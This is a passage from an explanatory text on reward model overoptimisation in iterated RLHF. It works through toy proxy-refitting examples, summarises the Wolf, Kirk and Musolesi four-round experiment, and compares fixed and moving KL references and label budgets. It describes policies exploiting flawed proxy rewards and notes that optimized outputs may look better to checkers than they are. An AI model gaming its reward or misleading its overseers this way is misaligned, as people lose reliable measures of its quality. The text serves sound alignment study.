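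Near x = 0, the true reward is close to 2x, so base data give θ = 2. For a given θ, the best policy has x = θ/c. Data from that policy give θ = 2 − x, the true reward divided by x, so the next policy moves x to (2 − x)/c. The table shows this process for two penalties. In the last two columns, the developer fits θ to the data from all rounds instead of only the latest round.

| Round | x, c = 2 | True reward | x, c = 0.5 | True reward | x, c = 0.5, all data | True reward |
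|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −4 | −24 | −4 | −24 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 12 | −120 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.86 | −20 | −440 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.89 | none | none | 1.33 | 0.89 |

With c = 0.5, the proxy predicts a reward of 8 for the first policy. New data correct this error, but the corrected proxy is still a straight line, and the next optimization follows it too far in the other direction. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by −1/c, so refitting to the latest data converges only if c is above 1.

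Keeping the old data stops the divergence, because the errors on either side of zero offset each other. In this case the fit happens to reach the stable point exactly in the fourth round. With other penalties, reaching it can take much longer, because least squares gives the most weight to the most extreme outputs and the early mistakes continue to dominate the fit. The developer also has to deploy three terrible policies along the way, or at least sample and label their outputs.

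With c = 2, the first policy happens to have the best possible true reward, and refitting on new data lowers that reward slightly, to 0.89. At the stable point, the proxy correctly predicts the reward of the current outputs. But its slope there is 1.33 and the true slope is 0.67, so it still overestimates the benefit of moving further from the base.

Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example about income tax. A worker faces a tax rate that rises with income and wrongly believes that the rate is constant. If the worker's model makes tax proportional to income, the worker learns the average tax rate, which is below the rate on the next dollar, and therefore works too much. If the model also has an intercept, the worker learns the correct expected rate on the next dollar and chooses the right amount of work. Both models are wrong, but the second is right about the effect of a small change, and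 the decision depends only on that. (This result assumes normally distributed income shocks.)

Adding an intercept to the proxy would similarly give it the correct slope of 2 − 2x near the current policy, if the policy's outputs vary enough to estimate that slope. New data are therefore most useful if the refitted proxy predicts which direction improves the outputs, as well as how good the current ones are.

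### Choosing inputs to learn from

A developer might instead choose inputs for what they would reveal. Bayesian experimental design usually picks the input with the highest expected information gain,

E[ log p(y|x,θ) − log p(y|x) ]

Here the average is over the current belief about θ and the responses the model predicts. The calculation relies on the model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

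Suppose the analyst fitting the straight line to x² can choose any inputs between 0 and 2. For a straight line with known noise, the most informative inputs are 0 and 2, because the line's predictions are most uncertain there. Measurements at those inputs give the line y = 2x, whose mean squared error over the whole interval is 0.533, compared with 0.089 for the line fitted to evenly spread inputs. The analyst can't detect the problem from these measurements, because a straight line can fit the average response at two points perfectly.

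Tang and colleagues, whose paper on misspecified learners came up earlier, split the error of a fitted model f̂ into three parts. Let f_true be the true function and f_best the member of the model's family with the lowest error on the inputs in use. Then the mean squared error in use is

E[(f_best − f_true)²] + E[(f̂ − f_best)²] + 2·E[(f_best − f_true)·(f̂ − f_best)]

The first part is the misspecification, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the distance between the fitted model and the best one. The third is positive if the two discrepancies tend to point in the same direction, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification. If they tend to point in opposite directions, the third part is negative and partly cancels the second.

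In the example, the three parts are 0.089, 0.444 and 0. The last part is zero because the analyst uses linear least squares, where the two discrepancies are uncorrelated. In more complicated models it can have either sign, but it can cancel at most the second part, because f_best already has the lowest error the family allows.

They also derive an upper bound on the error. The bound is the sum of three terms, multiplied by the largest ratio between an input's frequency in use and its frequency in the sample. The terms are the square of the largest misspecification at any input, a sampling term that shrinks as 1/n, and a term for the interaction between the two discrepancies. More data shrink the sampling term but not the misspecification term. If a design draws 1% of its sample from a region that accounts for half of the inputs in use, the multiplier is at least 50.

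Their remedy is to score candidate inputs on how informative they are, how representative they are, and whether they are likely to offset the model's bias. In their experiments, this did better than selecting for informativeness, representativeness, or both. But the offsetting effect depends on the unknown true function, so a developer can only approximate it.

Tempering would not have helped the analyst who fitted the straight line. With a weak prior, a learning rate scales the information from every set of inputs by the same factor, so the ends of the interval remain the most informative and the fitted line stays the same. For a policy, the most informative outputs may be ones it rarely produces, so a developer who wants labels for the next policy has to balance how informative the outputs are against how closely they resemble what that policy will write.

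### Four rounds of new labels for a language model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests the full cycle on language models. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a data set for simulating human feedback, and a frozen gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward model usually had 70 million.

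In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They compared three design choices and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds; a sample from all rounds, with the total size held constant |
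| Proxy reward | Latest reward model; mean score of all models so far; lowest score of all models so far; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | Base policy; last round's policy; a blend of last round's starting and finished policies |

The penalty strength was only 0.0001, and some policies moved more than 200 nats from the base policy. At 200 nats, n labels from the base policy have an effective sample size of at most n/e²⁰⁰, which is too small for reweighting to work. Under the KL bound, the mean error could rise by up to 20 times its σ.

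In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base kept a positive gold score at these distances, whichever preference data the researchers used. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. But each round helped less after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

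Training the proxy on all preference data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this proxy had four times as much data as the first one, and Wolf and colleagues point out that larger training sets are known to reduce overoptimization. But a proxy trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse with no more data than the first proxy had, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Which policy wrote the replies also seems to matter.

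Old data may still be useful because a policy that restarts from the base produces outputs like those of earlier rounds before it produces new ones. A proxy trained only on the latest outputs could score those intermediate outputs incorrectly. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the benefit of having more data.

Combining the reward models worked less well than combining the data. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest score worked considerably better, and by the fourth round both approached the results from using all the data.

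Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies. They rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved past the kind of replies in the proxy's training data. It rose fastest in the first round. New data kept the proxy accurate for longer, but optimization still moved the policy beyond the replies that the data covered.

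They also point out that the convergence theorem for repeated retraining may not apply here, because optimization can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. If two reward models differ by at most 0.001 on every reply, the probabilities that their optimal policies assign to the same reply at β = 0.0001 can differ by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 500 million.

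Because the gold model never changed, the experiment tests only the effect of new inputs.

### Restarting or continuing

The starting policy made a large difference, and restarting from the base in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with a mean gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, which means the policy's outputs had become less varied. Blended starting policies improved steadily, but the most severely overoptimized runs did not recover, and blending did not match the results of restarting from the base.

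The researchers also moved the reference for the blended policies, measuring the KL penalty from each round's starting policy. The three-output example shows why moving the reference can preserve old mistakes. In that example, only B has any true reward, but C has a higher proxy reward. Suppose the developer optimizes with β = 0.5, labels the resulting outputs, and corrects C's proxy reward to 0. In later rounds, the developer can measure the KL penalty from either the original base policy or the latest policy.

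| Round | Share of B, fixed reference | Share of C, fixed reference | Share of B, moving reference | Share of C, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 89% | 8% | 89% |
| 2 | 71% | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 3 | 71% | 2% | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 71% | 2% | 97% | 3% |

The mean true reward equals the share of B. With a fixed reference, one correction is enough, because the new policy depends only on the base policy and the corrected proxy. With a moving reference, the latest policy is the prior for the next one. That prior includes the effect of the first proxy's mistake, so C is still the most common output in the second round, even though the proxy now scores it correctly.

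From the third round on, the moving reference gives better results. A fixed reference keeps B at 71% however many rounds the developer runs, while a moving one lets the corrected proxy's influence accumulate. Wolf and colleagues describe the same trade-off, saying that restarting from the base limits the gains from further optimization. They suggest that blended policies might catch up after more rounds, especially with larger reward models. However, the table assumes perfect optimization. A real policy that has nearly stopped producing B will rarely sample it during training, so recovery could be much slower.

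With a moving reference, the outcome also depends more on whether the proxy's direction is right. In the example with true reward 2x − x², let c = 2 and measure the penalty from the latest x. The refitted proxy θx then moves the policy to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, where the true reward is 0, the same as at the start. Because the penalty no longer pulls the policy back toward the base, the policy stops only when the proxy's slope reaches zero. If the proxy has an intercept and its slope is correct near the current policy, the policy moves to x = 1, where the true reward is highest, and stays there. With a fixed reference, the same proxy would make the policy alternate between 1 and 0.

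This may help explain why Ackermann and colleagues got better results from moving the reference, while the more heavily optimized policies in this experiment did better when they restarted. A moving reference allows further progress if the policy has not gone far wrong and the proxy still points in the right direction, whereas a fixed reference gives a policy that has already overoptimized an earlier policy to return to.

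### What new labels are worth

Labeling outputs from intermediate policies can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to check a proxy before optimizing further. In the Gaussian example, if the developer goes directly from the base policy to β = 0.5, 10,000 labels from the base policy are worth about 3 for predicting the proxy's error at β = 0.5. If the developer instead stops at β = 1 and labels 10,000 outputs there, those labels are worth about 1,350, because the factor 1 + χ² depends only on the change in 1/β, which is now 1 instead of 2.

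More generally, if the developer divides the change in 1/β into k equal steps, they need 1,000k·exp(8/k²) labels in total to get an effective sample size of 1,000 for each step.

| Steps | Labels per step | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,980,958 | 2,980,958 |
| 2 | 7,389 | 14,778 |
| 4 | 1,649 | 6,595 |
| 8 | 1,133 | 9,065 |

Four steps cost the least here. With fewer, the weights are too uneven, and with more, the developer pays for new labels before the old ones have lost much value. A developer who only wants to measure the finished policy could label 1,000 of its outputs directly. But the intermediate labels let the developer predict the error before each move, while there is still time to correct the proxy or stop.

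The calculation assumes the developer knows which policy comes next. If refitting changes the proxy, it also changes the next policy, and the labels may cover that policy less well. Labels from the current policy also provide little information about outputs it now rarely produces. In the three-output example, output A makes up 3% of outputs after the first round, so a developer who discarded the old data would have about 30 examples of A among 1,000 new labels.

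### What a moving reference still guarantees

The original bound described how much the mean error could rise relative to the base policy. With a moving reference, each round has its own bound. Let π_k be the policy after round k and e_k the error of the proxy used in that round. If this error is sub-Gaussian with constant σ_k under the previous policy, then the earlier proof gives

E_{π_k}[e_k] ≤ E_{π_{k−1}}[e_k] + σ_k·√(2·KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}))

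The developer can estimate the first term from new labels if they keep some of those labels out of the proxy's training data. A large divergence from the original base policy no longer affects this bound, because the developer has measured the error as the policy changed. σ_k is still hard to estimate.

Without new labels, small steps look safer than they are. In the Gaussian example, a step with β = 1 moves the policy 1 nat from where it started, but k such steps with an unchanged proxy move it k² nats from the base, because the shifts in the mean add up and the divergence grows with the square of the total shift. Ten steps of 1 nat each therefore end 100 nats from the base.

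Density caps multiply in the same way. Suppose that no output becomes more than 16 times as likely in any round, and that one in a million of the base policy's outputs is harmful. After four rounds, an output could be up to 16⁴ = 65,536 times as likely as under the base policy, so up to 6.6% of outputs could be harmful.

New labels replace this growing limit with a fixed one. If people check 1,000 outputs of the latest policy and find none harmful, then the harmful share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and after the next round it can be at most 4.8%. With 10,000 checked outputs, the limit falls to 0.48%. The limit depends on the number of checks and the size of the next step, but not on how many rounds came before. It holds only if the checkers can recognize the harm, and an optimized policy may produce outputs that look better than they are.

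People can respond only to a policy they have encountered, so their reactions need an additional check. In the citation example, approval of replies with citations was 70% under the base policy. If the developer deploys a policy that cites sources in 20% of its replies, new ratings will show whether approval of cited replies has fallen to 64% or to 40%. But these ratings measure reactions only to that policy, so the developer still has to make an assumption about how raters will respond to the next one.
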